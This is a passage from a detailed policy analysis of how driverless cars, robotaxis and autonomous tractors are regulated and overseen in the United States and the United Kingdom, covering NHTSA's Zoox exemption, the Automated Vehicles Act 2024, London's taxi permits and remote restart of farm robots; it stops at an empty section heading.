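The Teamsters, the main lorry drivers' union, want the law to require a trained person in every heavy automated vehicle. California's legislature passed such bills in 2023 and 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. The union's case is partly about jobs, but drivers also do safety tasks besides steering, and a company that removes the driver has to find a substitute for each one. Federal rules, for example, require a lorry driver who stops on a highway shoulder to put out warning triangles within ten minutes. In October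 2025, federal regulators let Aurora use flashing lights on the cab instead.

### California's permits and Texas's lighter rules

In California, a company needs permission from two agencies to run a driverless passenger service. The DMV decides whether its cars may use the roads, with separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may carry passengers and whether it may charge them.

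Nuro received a DMV permit in April 2026 to test cars with nobody at the wheel. Its CPUC permit, announced in May, let it carry passengers in test cars with a safety driver, but not in driverless ones. Neither permit allowed paid rides. To sell driverless rides to the public, a company needs a deployment permit from each agency.

California also regulates remote staff. Its 2018 rules for driverless testing required companies to train their remote operators and to certify that each had the right class of driving licence. This year's rules add the stop command and the 30-second limit for answering emergency officials.

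A 2017 Texas law allowed vehicles to drive themselves with nobody aboard and stopped cities from making their own rules for them. Companies could start a driverless service without a state permit until a 2025 law, Senate Bill 2807, introduced a single authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles. A company must declare that its vehicles can obey traffic law and reach a minimal risk condition if the driving system fails. It must also give the state a plan explaining how emergency workers should deal with the vehicles. The state can restrict, suspend or cancel the authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public.

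California can therefore stop a company between stages, while Texas acts mostly after something has gone wrong. California's approach gives officials more chances to notice a weak remote assistance operation before thousands of people depend on it. But it didn't prevent the strandings during the San Francisco power cut, because Waymo already had every permit it needed.

Uber, Nuro and Lucid chose California for their first driverless tests on public roads, even though Texas has lighter rules. They still use safety drivers in Houston, which is due to become their second market later in 2027. A company's testing and commercial plans may influence where it first goes driverless more than the number of permits a state requires.

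### Federal standards written for a driver

States decide who may operate a driverless fleet, while the federal government regulates the vehicles' equipment. NHTSA issues the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles comply. Officials wrote many of these standards decades ago, assuming that every car has a driver. The standards on wipers and defrosting, for example, exist so that a driver can see through the windscreen.

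The brake standard directly requires a foot pedal for the main brakes and a hand or foot control for the parking brake, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*. NHTSA confirmed that no standard requires an accelerator pedal, according to Cannon's *DOT ready to put the brakes on brake pedal requirement* (2026).

In June 2026, Transport Topics reported that nobody knew whether regulators planned to change the rules that affect steering wheels. That uncertainty had already contributed to General Motors' decision in 2024 to abandon the Origin, a driverless vehicle without manual controls. The Lucid Gravity and Waymo's current fleet avoid the problem because they have steering wheels.

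A manufacturer that wants to depart from the standards can apply for two kinds of exemption, which NHTSA describes in *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). A special exemption covers purposes such as research and demonstrations. From 2016 to 2025, NHTSA issued these for more than 460 imported automated vehicles, but until April 2025 it did not offer them for vehicles built in the United States. A general exemption allows commercial use, but the manufacturer must meet one of four legal tests, such as showing that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies. NHTSA must also invite public comment and find that the exemption is in the public interest.

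### What NHTSA approved for Zoox

Zoox told NHTSA that it had tried from the start to design its taxi to meet every applicable standard. It self-certified the vehicle in 2022, but NHTSA questioned the certification. The dispute ended in August 2025, when the agency granted a special exemption for demonstrations, which allowed Zoox to give free rides but not run a commercial service.

The commercial approval followed on 30 July 2026, when NHTSA (2026) exempted Zoox from parts of eight standards, covering defrosting, wipers, lights, rear visibility, brakes, window glass and two kinds of crash protection. The exemption lasts until 31 July 2028 and allows up to 2,500 vehicles a year. Zoox had 105 vehicles when the exemption was granted.

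NHTSA compared Zoox's equipment with the requirements it was waiving and concluded that the vehicle was at least as safe as one that met them. This comparison did not cover how well the system drives. Jonathan Morrison, NHTSA's administrator, said the agency still wanted to make sure the system would "operate appropriately", according to Carrier Management (2026). The caution seems justified, because Zoox had recently recalled the software in all 105 vehicles after one drove into the scene of a fire, as Tolomia reported in *Amazon's Zoox wins federal clearance to deploy paid robotaxis without steering wheels* (2026).

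NHTSA therefore attached conditions. Zoox must have trained remote assistants available at all times, all of them in the United States. It may not carry children under eight without an older companion or operate in bad weather. It must report inappropriate stops and send NHTSA monthly figures on events such as lane departures and disengagements of the driving system. The agency can change or cancel Zoox's permission, and can order every vehicle to stop operating if it finds an imminent safety risk. The law firm Baker Donelson calls this last power a "kill switch" in *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*.

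These conditions give the federal government more control over Zoox than over Waymo, although the two companies offer much the same service. NHTSA could set terms for Zoox's remote staff because Zoox's cars lack manual controls and therefore need an exemption. Waymo can keep half its remote staff in the Philippines because its cars have steering wheels and need no exemption. NHTSA can investigate Waymo and seek recalls, but it has no exemption to withdraw.

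That power may not last. NHTSA said in its announcement of the Zoox decision, *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, that individual exemptions may become unnecessary once it updates its standards. The conditions about weather, remote staff and the fleetwide stop would then not apply to new designs unless another rule replaced them.

Tesla has designed a two-seat taxi, the Cybercab, without a steering wheel or pedals, and it may not wait for the new standards. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) argues that the Zoox ruling should make Tesla more confident about going ahead without an exemption, because NHTSA acknowledged in the ruling that the agency has limited authority over automated vehicles. But Zoox's long dispute over self-certification is a reason for Tesla to be careful.

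### The brake pedal proposal

NHTSA has proposed changes to five standards for vehicles that only an automated driving system can drive. In March and April 2026, it proposed dropping the requirements for a gear display, windscreen defrosting and wipers, and allowing the tyre information label to go on the left side if a vehicle has no driver's side. On 26 June, it proposed removing the requirement for hand or foot brake controls, and it later extended the comment period by 30 days, into late August. NHTSA also plans changes to the standards for mirrors, lights, dashboard controls and electronic stability control.

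The brake proposal concerns how someone operates the brakes, and NHTSA says it would keep the required braking performance the same. The current test measures how far a car travels after a driver presses the pedal with a limited force. If a car has no pedal, testers need another way to command the same stop, so the proposal also changes the test procedures. A car that people can still drive would have to keep all its existing manual controls. For example, a manufacturer could not remove the brake pedal from a Lucid Gravity and leave the steering wheel for occasional use.

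NHTSA is also working on performance standards for the driving systems themselves, but these will take longer. It began the process in March 2026, and in July it announced a three-year, $5 million research partnership to gather data. In June, the United States voted for the UN's new global rules on automated driving. That vote commits the country, under the relevant treaty, to consider adopting the rules, but they don't automatically apply to US cars. Vehicles without manual controls could therefore become routine before there is any federal standard for how well they must drive.

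### Should the controls stay?

A passenger who grabs the wheel of a driverless car may well make matters worse. Even people in the driver's seat need a few seconds to take over, and a taxi passenger may be asleep, drunk or unable to drive. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says that a passenger could accidentally override the system by pressing a brake pedal. On a freeway, that could cause a crash behind the car.

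Removing the steering wheel from Waymo's cars would matter little to passengers, who can't drive the car anyway. It would matter more to firefighters and police officers, because they sometimes have to drive an empty car out of the way. A Zoox has no steering wheel, so if its remote staff couldn't move it, the crews would have to tow or push it.

Removing the controls would also make it harder for companies and regulators to reverse a decision to run without a driver. When PACCAR wanted a person back in Aurora's lorries, Aurora could put one in the driver's seat because the lorries still had a seat and a steering wheel. California's DMV can now order a company to have a person on board, but in a car without controls that person could do little more than ask it to stop. Zoox has tested with safety drivers in ordinary SUVs fitted with its sensors and software. This helps to test the software,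 but the SUVs don't brake or turn exactly like Zoox's own vehicle.

Two simpler controls would preserve most of the benefit of human override. Passengers need a stop button for failures that develop slowly, such as a car heading down a flooded street. Emergency crews need a secure way to move the vehicle at walking pace, even when the phone network is down. Neither control requires a steering wheel that any passenger can grab. NHTSA's July summary of the brake proposal mentions neither, so manufacturers might not have to provide them.

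### Where Congress stands

Congress has debated national rules for driverless cars since 2017 without agreeing on a general law. The main House bill, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would raise the annual limit on exempt vehicles from 2,500 to 90,000 per manufacturer. It would also require companies to prepare a safety case, a documented argument that their vehicle is safe enough. A House subcommittee approved a version in February. Another bill, the AMERICA DRIVES Act, would let driverless lorries cross state lines with nobody aboard. Neither appears to have become law by early December.

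The limit on exemptions gives large fleets a reason to keep the steering wheel. Uber has committed to buying at least 35,000 Lucids over six years, or about 5,800 a year, which is more than twice what an exemption would allow if Lucid left out the controls. If NHTSA finishes changing its standards, manufacturers won't need exemptions, and the limit will no longer matter, whether or not Congress raises it.

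## Trials and law in the United Kingdom

Unlike US federal rules, which start from a vehicle's equipment, the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* starts from who is responsible for each journey. It classifies self-driving vehicles by whether someone on board must be able to take over. Most of the Act is not yet in force, so companies in London work under older rules or a new permit scheme for passenger services. The city's first self-driving taxi service has a driver in every car.

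### What counts as self-driving

A vehicle passes the Act's self-driving test if it can drive safely and legally with nobody controlling it or watching the road in order to intervene immediately. A Tesla fails if its owner has to supervise it, and so does any taxi that relies on a safety driver. Ministers must assess each vehicle for particular places and circumstances, so a car could pass for motorways but not for towns.

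The Act also requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles, aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That is a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Ministers cannot authorise any vehicle under the Act until both Houses of Parliament have approved the statement. According to *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (Bourne, 2026), the Department for Transport consulted from 17 June to 9 September 2026 on a draft containing ten principles.

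### The user-in-charge

Each authorisation must specify whether the self-driving feature needs a user-in-charge. Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), defines a user-in-charge as a person who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it, but is not controlling it. A person has this role only while an authorised feature is engaged, so nobody in Britain can have it yet.

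The user-in-charge has to take over after a transition demand. The Act requires ministers to set rules so that anyone who may legally hold the role, including disabled people, can perceive the demand. The user-in-charge must have enough time to prepare and start driving, and the car must keep driving safely in the meantime. When the time runs out, the car must give another alert and handle the situation safely if the person has not responded.

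The Act does not specify how long the person has to take over. The law firm DWF, in *Clearing the road ahead*, argues for one standard period for all cars, longer than the ten seconds in the UN's lane-keeping rules. Some drivers would need it, since the slowest in one simulator study took nearly 26 seconds. But a longer period helps only with events the car can foresee, and the car still has to handle sudden ones itself.

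In return for being ready to take over, the user-in-charge gets immunity from offences that arise from the way the car drives. Suppose a car gives its user ten seconds to take over. If it jumps a red light after five seconds, while she is putting away her laptop, she has committed no offence. If she takes over after eight seconds and the car has already moved into the wrong lane, she is still protected, as long as she then drives as a careful and competent driver would. The immunity ends after ten seconds, unless the offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with her lack of response.

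The immunity also does not cover the driver's own condition or qualifications, so a drunk or unlicensed user-in-charge still commits an offence. It excludes unpaid tolls, cars that the user leaves parked illegally, and users who have tampered with the car to make the feature work where it shouldn't.

If a user-in-charge climbs into the back seat, the law still treats that person as the driver until someone else takes over or the feature is switched off. On a plain reading, however, the immunity does not cover what the car does after the move, because it protects only someone who is in a position to take control.

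British law will require less of the user-in-charge than SAE expects of a Level 3 user, who must react to some failures that trigger no demand to take over, such as a burst tyre. A user-in-charge who does nothing after a tyre bursts would normally keep the immunity, because only the end of a transition period removes it. But it will be an offence to use the car if its dangerous state would have been obvious to a careful user when the feature was engaged. This division seems fair, since someone watching a film may not understand what has happened, but it means the car has to detect the burst tyre.

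Anyone who relies on the immunity in court must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended. The best evidence will usually be the car's log, which the manufacturer is likely to hold. The Act allows ministers to make rules requiring companies to collect and share data, and drivers will need those rules to give them access to the log.

### A licensed operator instead of a driver

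If a vehicle can travel without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The operator has "general responsibility" for detecting and responding to problems. The company responsible for keeping the vehicle up to the self-driving standard is called the authorised self-driving entity. One company can hold both roles, and a taxi firm that builds its own driving system probably would.

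The Act does not require the operator to be able to drive the car remotely. It therefore allows journeys on which nobody can take over, and makes a company answerable for what happens on them. The same rule applies to private cars, so a family whose car could drive home with everyone in the back would still need a licensed operator to oversee the trip.

It will be an offence to use a vehicle on the road with nobody in a position to control it and no licensed operator overseeing an authorised feature. The maximum sentence will be two years in prison, rising to five years if the vehicle seriously injures someone and to life if it kills someone. A user-in-charge who moves to the back seat could also commit this offence if the car's feature is not authorised to work without a user-in-charge.

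Ministers will also be able to suspend the authorisation of a whole type of vehicle after a single traffic infraction, or while they investigate a suspected one. The suspension can take effect as soon as they notify the company. A person who could not reasonably have known about the suspension, for example because they were already on a motorway when the notice went out, keeps the immunity. The Act leaves ministers to decide how companies should warn people in that position.

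The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) describes the scheme's independent inspectors, who will investigate incidents to find the cause rather than assign blame, as Britain already does for air and rail accidents. In the United States, the NTSB did this work after the crash in Tempe.

### What is in force

The department aims to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. It still has to write much of the detail, and in 2025 it planned a further consultation for the second half of 2026, according to TransportXtra's *Self-driving technology framework consultation launched*.

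Part 5 of the Act, on permits for passenger services, came into force early, on 15 May 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93* lists the exceptions. The most important is section 84, which provides for civil sanctions against permit holders who break their conditions. Until it takes effect, officials can suspend or withdraw a permit but cannot impose the Act's fines. Suspension is a strong threat against a company that depends on one permit, but too severe for a minor breach.

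### When the safety driver is somewhere else

Companies can already test self-driving technology on any British road if they have a roadworthy vehicle, insurance, and a driver or operator who is ready, able and willing to resume control. The government's 2019 trialling code allows this person to be "in or out of the vehicle", according to the official guide *Automated passenger service permits* (2026).

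*Automated passenger services permitting in London*, a letter from the transport department (Connick, 2026), adds that this person must be competent and hold a licence for that category of vehicle. The code also sets expectations for training and a documented safety case. It is not legally binding, but a court may take a company's compliance into account after a crash. A company does not need a special permit for tests without passengers, and does not always need permission from Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority (TfL, 2025).

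A safety driver outside the car faces the same latency as any remote driver, and can't feel the car begin to skid or hear the tyres. The code's wording treats safety drivers inside and outside the car alike, but a company should run its cars more slowly when the safety driver is outside.

There is otherwise little British law on remote driving. In 2023 the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises the government on law reform, found that no law expressly required a driver to be in the vehicle. It recommended banning remote driving from abroad and requiring special permission for remote driving when nobody in the car could take over. The 2024 Act did not create a licensing scheme for remote drivers, but a few of its provisions affect them. A user-in-charge must be in the vehicle, so a remote driver cannot be one and cannot claim the immunity. But the new offence of using a vehicle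 without a driver applies only if nobody is in a position to control it, and its wording does not require whoever could control it to be on board. The Act also extends the offence of tampering with a vehicle to cover remote-control equipment and its software.

The rules are stricter for cars that run without a safety driver. Under the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), companies must show that remote assistance is "limited to advice only". A car that needs a person to control it does not count as driving itself and belongs in a trial under the code, where a remote person may drive it.

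Waymo's usual remote assistance should fit this rule. Tesla's practice of letting staff drive a stuck taxi remotely at up to 10 mph apparently would not, and it is doubtful whether Waymo's tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph would. But the department expects companies to plan for moving a vehicle in an emergency, even if it is damaged. If remote staff can only advise, someone may have to travel to the car to move it. A narrow exception for remote driving at walking pace would be safer than leaving a taxi blocking a fire station until someone arrives.

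The department also asks for evidence about latency, network coverage and what happens when the connection fails. It expects staff to hold a UK driving licence "if applicable", which leaves open whether Waymo could use its workers in the Philippines for London.

### Two routes to a self-driving taxi

A company can carry passengers in London under two legal routes. The older one is private hire licensing, which covers minicabs and ordinary Uber cars. TfL licenses both the vehicle and the driver. The licensed driver must sit in the driver's seat, stay ready to intervene and remain legally responsible for the whole journey, even when software is driving (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*).

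The newer route is a permit for automated passenger services under Part 5 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. The permit can cover self-driving vehicles or trials to develop them, so a company can use it with or without a safety driver. Taxi and private hire law does not apply to a service that runs within its permit, but a safety driver in a taxi service under a permit still needs a taxi or private hire driver's licence. The licence does not have to come from the city where the car operates.

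To carry passengers without a safety driver, a company needs three things besides ordinary vehicle approval and registration:

1. A vehicle special order exempts the car from rules it cannot meet, such as the ban on leaving a vehicle unattended. The Vehicle Certification Agency audits the company, reviews its safety case and checks the evidence with its own tests on roads, on tracks and in simulation.
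2. The transport secretary then has to list the car, under a 2018 law, as able to drive itself safely and lawfully. Once a car is on the list, its insurer is liable for accidents it causes while driving itself.
3. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) grants the passenger permit, after inspecting the operation and consulting the emergency services and traffic authorities.

The agencies can work on all three at once. Vehicles with no driver's seat or manual controls are unlikely to get approval under current rules, so Britain's first driverless taxis will probably have steering wheels. A firefighter may be able to drive a stranded one away if the company allows it.

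The regulations for the permit scheme, statutory instrument 2026/439, are mostly procedural. They cap a permit at five years, the same as a private hire operator's licence, although the first permits will last only about 12 to 18 months. A company must apply for renewal between six and two months before its permit expires, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport adopted Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations*. The regulations also cover how officials can vary, suspend or withdraw a permit, and how a company can ask for a review. The standards a company must meet are in guidance, which the department can change more quickly than the regulations as it learns from the first services.

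That guidance usefully requires companies to report collisions within 24 hours. The department may also collect data on how remote assistance supports safety, which could produce the kind of figures that US companies refused to give Senator Markey. The guidance is harder to defend where it lists a failure to reach a minimal risk condition as a "non-critical" incident, unless it causes harm or could reasonably have done so. For a car with nobody to take over, such an incident means the last fallback has failed, and regulators should want to know about every case within a day. California gives companies 30 seconds to answer an emergency official's call, but the British guidance for applicants sets no fixed time.

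| Arrangement | Who must be able to take over | Who is responsible for the driving | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial under the code | Safety driver, in or out of the vehicle | The safety driver | Allowed now |
| Private hire taxi | Licensed driver in the seat | That driver | Wayve and Uber, since 3 September |
| Driverless taxi under a permit | Nobody; remote staff only advise | Permit holder and its partners | Open since 15 May; no known permit |
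| Car with a user-in-charge | The user-in-charge, after a transition demand | The authorised company, until the transition period ends | Due in the second half of 2027 |
| Car without a user-in-charge | Nobody; a licensed operator responds to problems | The authorised company and the operator | Due in the second half of 2027 |

### Six weeks for London to decide

The DVSA cannot grant a permit for a taxi-like service in London without TfL's consent. Once the DVSA makes a written request, TfL has six weeks to answer. If it doesn't answer, or refuses without giving written reasons, the law treats it as having consented. A refusal with reasons ends the application, and the Act provides no specific right of appeal.

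The national agencies judge whether the car can drive safely, so TfL does not have to. It can consider matters such as congestion, where the cars will wait between trips, and how well the service fits the mayor's transport strategy. It cannot consent on condition that the company changes its plan, so any bargaining has to happen before the formal request, and the informal talks may matter more to TfL than the six weeks.

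San Francisco has no veto like TfL's, so its mayor had to ask the state for new rules after Waymos blocked traffic on the Fourth of July. But TfL's power mostly ends once it has consented to a service. The DVSA then monitors the service and decides whether to suspend it. If stalled taxis blocked a London junction, TfL could complain but could not withdraw the permit.

### A driver in every car

Wayve, a British company that develops driving software, and Uber chose the private hire route. *TfL licenses robotaxis for supervised Uber trips in London* (Ingham, 2026) reported in August that TfL had licensed their cars. The service began carrying paying passengers on 3 September 2026. A photograph with Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026) shows a driver with his hands ready to intervene. According to Popa, a Bloomberg reporter who took a ride also described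 hands hovering over the wheel.

That posture helps a great deal at city speeds. From 20 mph, a driver who reacts within a second can stop the car in about 15 metres, while an inattentive driver who needs three seconds takes about 33. But the driver has to stay ready for a whole shift in a car that rarely needs help, and Bainbridge thought people do this kind of monitoring badly. London's streets may help by giving the driver plenty to watch. The Irish Times' *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London's narrow streets* (2026) describes a medieval maze full of buses, cyclists and jaywalking pedestrians.

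The legal arrangement resembles the one in Tempe, where prosecutors charged the safety driver and not Uber. If Wayve's software runs a red light, the person in the seat is responsible, even though Wayve wrote the software and can update it overnight. The immunity in the 2024 Act will not help, because it protects only a user-in-charge, and a car that needs a driver watching the road and ready to intervene does not count as self-driving. This gives drivers a strong reason to pay attention, but gives Wayve less reason to fix a fault that its drivers usually catch.

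Popa attributes the driver's presence to the law rather than the technology. This is only partly convincing, because the companies chose a licence that requires a driver when they could have applied for a permit that does not. They may have done so out of caution, because of the software's limits, or because private hire licensing was quicker.

Waymo has also been testing in London, where the trialling code requires it to have someone ready to take over. In April it was planning to launch a fully driverless service by September, according to *DfT sets out criteria for companies planning fully driverless pilots* (Huseyin, 2026), but it missed that date. On 4 September, Popa reported that no company in London had completed even the first stage of the permit process. The DVSA does not appear to have granted a permit since then, and in October a London Assembly report described driverless services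 as yet to launch in Europe.

### The London Assembly's objections

The London Assembly, which scrutinises the mayor, spent several months investigating driverless taxis. In August its transport committee said it did not expect Transport for London (TfL) to consent to fully driverless services yet, according to Highways Magazine's *TfL grants approval*. In its October report, *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the committee called on the government to give TfL the power to license driverless services.

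The operators' main argument is safety. According to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Call for evidence* (2026), supporters typically argue that self-driving cars are less likely to crash than human drivers. In the government announcement *Passengers one step closer to booking taxi and bus-style self-driving vehicles*, Waymo cites its more than 500,000 rides a week in the United States and promises safer and more accessible transport. Wayve argues in the same announcement that Britain has what it needs to lead the world in the technology.

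The committee was not convinced that safety results from US cities would carry over to London's roads. It also heard from Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when driverless taxis arrived there and who questioned the companies' claims. The committee's doubt is reasonable, but it is a better reason to run a small pilot than to wait, because only driving in London can show how the cars perform there. Tests with a safety driver provide only some of that evidence.

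The committee's concerns about what happens without a driver are stronger. It heard of hesitant cars, unexpected manoeuvres and "disjointed interactions" with emergency services. It also found no convincing plan to protect passengers during an assault, a medical emergency or coercion. A minicab driver can move out of an ambulance's way, drive to a hospital or refuse to let an attacker in, and crash statistics do not measure any of this. The government's guidance suggests panic buttons and cabin cameras, but the person who responds may be miles away. The cars on trial are not wheelchair accessible, and the companies plan to run them without a driver to help disabled passengers get in.

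The government has a reasonable case for holding the power nationally. Connick argues that national control keeps safety standards consistent and puts the decision with people with the expertise, as the Law Commissions recommended. The government has no plans to change the roles. The transport department points out in *Ministers urged to give TfL final say on driverless taxis* that it cannot issue a London permit without TfL's consent.

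It makes sense for national experts to test the driving system, since TfL would otherwise have to duplicate their work. The case for letting them alone decide when to suspend a service is weaker, because TfL manages the main roads and will probably see a jam first. The government could keep the permit national and still let TfL order a temporary halt in a particular area, much as California's emergency officials can. The DVSA could perhaps achieve something similar by requiring permit holders to obey such orders as a condition of each permit.

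TfL has promised guidance on how it will decide, but the committee reported in October that TfL had given no publication date. The six-week limit will apply whether or not the guidance is ready.

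## From satellite steering to an empty tractor cab

Satellite guidance has steered tractors for more than twenty years with a driver in the cab. Removing the driver is a bigger change than it sounds, because the driver still watches for people, checks the implement behind the tractor and stops the tractor when something breaks.

### How satellite guidance works

A receiver on the cab roof picks up timed radio signals from navigation satellites and calculates its distance from each one. It needs at least four satellites to work out three coordinates and the error in its own clock. A timing error of a billionth of a second changes the calculated distance by 30 centimetres, and the upper atmosphere delays the signals by varying amounts. Deutsche Telekom describes a test in which small robots using standard, uncorrected positioning strayed up to half a metre from their path. A tractor that far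 off its path would crush plants in rows 76 centimetres apart, a common spacing for corn.

A correction signal removes most of this error. In simplified form, the tractor measures its position as *p* + *e*₁, where *p* is the true position and *e*₁ is the error. A base station at a surveyed point compares its measured position with its known one and sends the tractor the difference, *e*₂. The tractor subtracts this, leaving an error of *e*₁ − *e*₂, which is small if the two receivers are within a few miles of each other, because their signals pass through much the same atmosphere. The most accurate common method, real-time kinematic correction (RTK), applies this idea to measurements of the radio waves themselves, which have a wavelength of only about 19 centimetres.

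John Deere's *StarFire 7500 Receiver* gives an accuracy from one pass to the next of plus or minus 15 centimetres with the company's basic correction and 2.5 centimetres with RTK. With a cultivator six metres wide, a 15-centimetre overlap wastes 2.5 per cent of each pass, and a 2.5-centimetre overlap wastes 0.4 per cent. With the basic correction, the measured position also drifts over time, according to Deer Equipment's *StarFire™ 7000 Receiver*, so a line saved in spring may be in the wrong place by autumn.

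The driver then creates a line for the tractor to follow, for example by marking a point at each end of the field, and the software repeats it across the field, spacing the lines one implement width apart. Once the tractor is on a line, the driver presses a button and the system takes over the steering. It measures how far the tractor is from the line and which way it is pointing, and turns the front wheels to reduce both errors. At 10 km/h, a tractor pointing two degrees off its line drifts about 10 centimetres sideways every second, so the system has to keep making small corrections. It also has to allow for slopes, because a receiver three metres above the ground moves 26 centimetres sideways when the tractor leans by five degrees.

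### How the driver overrides it

A driver can disengage AutoTrac, John Deere's guidance system, by turning the steering wheel or switching the system off. According to John Deere's *Deactivating AutoTrac*, it also disengages when the tractor slows below 0.5 km/h, so a driver who brakes without touching the wheel stays on the planned line until the tractor has almost stopped.

AutoTrac also disengages if the driver leaves the seat for more than seven seconds, during which a tractor at 10 km/h travels 19 metres. The delay lets a driver stand up briefly to look behind. A seat switch can't detect whether the driver is awake. Some machines instead monitor the driver's activity and release the steering after seven minutes without any. At 10 km/h a tractor crosses a field half a mile long in less than five minutes, so if the driver fell asleep and no alarm woke them, the tractor could reach the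 hedge before the monitor released the steering.

Guidance controls only the steering, so disengaging it does not stop the tractor. The driver still chooses the speed, watches for people and ditches, and notices if the implement is blocked. At the end of each row, the driver has to turn on to the next one and press the button again, according to John Deere's *Reactivating AutoTrac*. Newer tractors can automate the turn. An older John Deere manual makes the operator responsible for the machine's path at all times.

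A colleague can help with some of this work remotely by viewing the tractor's display and changing its settings. But John Deere's *G5 CommandCenter* says this remote access is not meant for adjusting the machine's motion, so only the person in the cab can stop the tractor.

### What an empty cab needs

An autonomous tractor first needs a map of the field's boundary. Tyler Zima, who manages tillage and autonomy products at the Deere dealer RDO Equipment, described the process in *What We've Learned After Two Years of John Deere Autonomous Tillage* (Kramer, 2026). Someone has to drive round the edge of the field with a satellite receiver, because satellite images are not accurate enough to show which side of a fence post the line runs on. The farmer also marks ponds and other places the tractor must avoid. Zima advises leaving out awkward corners that would take fewer than four passes and working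 them by hand.

The boundary keeps the tractor away from fixed hazards, but the tractor also has to detect anything that has arrived since the farmer drew the map. John Deere mounts 16 cameras round the cab roof. Pairs of cameras measure distance much as two eyes do, and software sorts what they see into categories. In the original version, these were ground, sky, trees, large objects and the tractor's own implement, according to Vision Systems Design's *John Deere Introduces Autonomous Tractor*. The implement needs its own category so that the tractor doesn't stop for the plough it is pulling. Deere says the system takes about 100 milliseconds to judge whether an area is safe to drive over.

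Monitoring the implement is harder. A driver can feel a plough snag or see straw build up round a tine, but many implements have no sensors to detect this. In Illinois Extension's *Your Farm and Autonomous Operations*, John Reid warned that a farmer could return to a field that the tractor appeared to have finished and find the work incomplete. Miller's *Deere Offers New Autonomous Upgrades* (2025) reports that Deere's cameras cover the attached tillage tool as well as the tractor. But a camera on the roof can't show how deep a tine is running. In Germany, the Fraunhofer IWU research institute is developing sensors that farmers could add to an existing cultivator to measure the load on it (idw's *Wenn der Grubber selbst merkt, dass etwas nicht stimmt* (2026)).

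Planters are further ahead because many already count seeds and measure depth. This matters when nobody is watching, because if one row of an eight-row planter blocked at the start of a four-hour run at 7 acres an hour, the equivalent of 3.5 acres would go unplanted before the next check.

People also need ways to stop the tractor. Sabanto, an Iowa company, sells a kit for converting ordinary tractors. Its *Technical specification* lists emergency stops on the machine, a remote stop and a handheld switch. A walker could press an emergency stop on the tractor without a phone or an account, but would have to approach a moving machine. The remote stop works from much further away but depends on the data link.

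Deere also takes precautions at the start. The operator must be about 150 feet away before the app shows the option to begin. The tractor then sounds its horn and flashes its lights before it moves.

### One branch, from detection to restart

If a Sabanto tractor's sensors detect a branch while it is planting at night, the tractor pauses and the supervisor gets an alert. Until recently, someone then had to drive to the field to check before the tractor could continue. Sabanto's *Obstacle Detection Override* describes a newer procedure, released first to test customers, that lets the supervisor restart it remotely.

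The supervisor opens the app and presses a button to resume, which starts live video from the front camera, typically within 30 seconds. The software blocks the final confirmation until the video is running. If the branch lies across the path, Sabanto tells the supervisor not to continue, so someone has to go and move it. If the branch only hangs over the edge of the path, the supervisor can confirm that the way is clear. The system saves pictures from every camera, records who approved the restart and ignores its existing detections for 60 seconds. The tractor should start moving within a few seconds.

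At 3 mph, the tractor can travel about 80 metres during that minute. Sabanto asks the supervisor to keep watching for at least that minute, which is sensible because it is unclear from the instructions whether a new obstacle would stop the tractor in that time. The video requirement covers only the front camera, so a supervisor could approve a restart without seeing someone beside the planter.

This gives the remote operator more authority than a Waymo worker has, because the operator's decision overrides the sensor. That is reasonable when the sensor has reacted to a shadow, but it removes a safeguard if a tired farmer approves the restart without looking properly.

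In Deere's system, a tractor facing an object would stop and send five pictures to Blue River, Deere's technology subsidiary, where a reviewer would decide what the tractor should do next. Usually it would drive round the object and rejoin its line on the other side. In AgriNews (2025), a Deere manager described farmers giving this instruction themselves, so who gives it may have changed or may depend on the case.

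Deere is stricter about people and vehicles. If the tractor stops for either, an operator has to return to the field to restart it. Sabanto allows a remote restart once a person has visibly moved away. Deere's rule is less convenient for the farmer but safer, because a person who is out of view may still be in the field.

### Stopping distance at 10 km/h

At 10 km/h, a tractor covers about 2.8 metres a second. Braking at 3 metres per second squared, the rate used in the table, adds 1.3 metres after the delay. Stopping could take longer on wet ground or with a heavy implement.

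| Delay before braking | What might take that long | Travel during the delay | Total stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | Deere's software judging an image | 0.3 m | 1.6 m |
| 1 second | A person in the field pressing a handheld switch | 2.8 m | 4.1 m |
| 5 seconds | A supervisor already watching the video | 14 m | 15 m |
| 30 seconds | A supervisor opening the app and waiting for video | 83 m | 85 m |

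A supervisor at home is therefore too slow to protect someone who steps in front of the tractor, so the tractor's own detection has to do it. Stopping the tractor remotely is useful for slower problems, such as a planter running out of seed or a tractor heading for a wet patch.

Stopping distance rises quickly with speed. PTx, part of the machinery group AGCO, sells OutRun, a system that can drive a tractor and grain cart at up to 15 mph. At that speed, with a one-second delay and the same braking, the tractor would need about 14 metres to stop, and probably more with a full cart. Pottinger, the Kentucky farmer described below, planted at 2.8 mph for better seed depth. With the same delay and braking, his tractor would need only 1.5 metres.

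### Deere, OutRun and Sabanto compared

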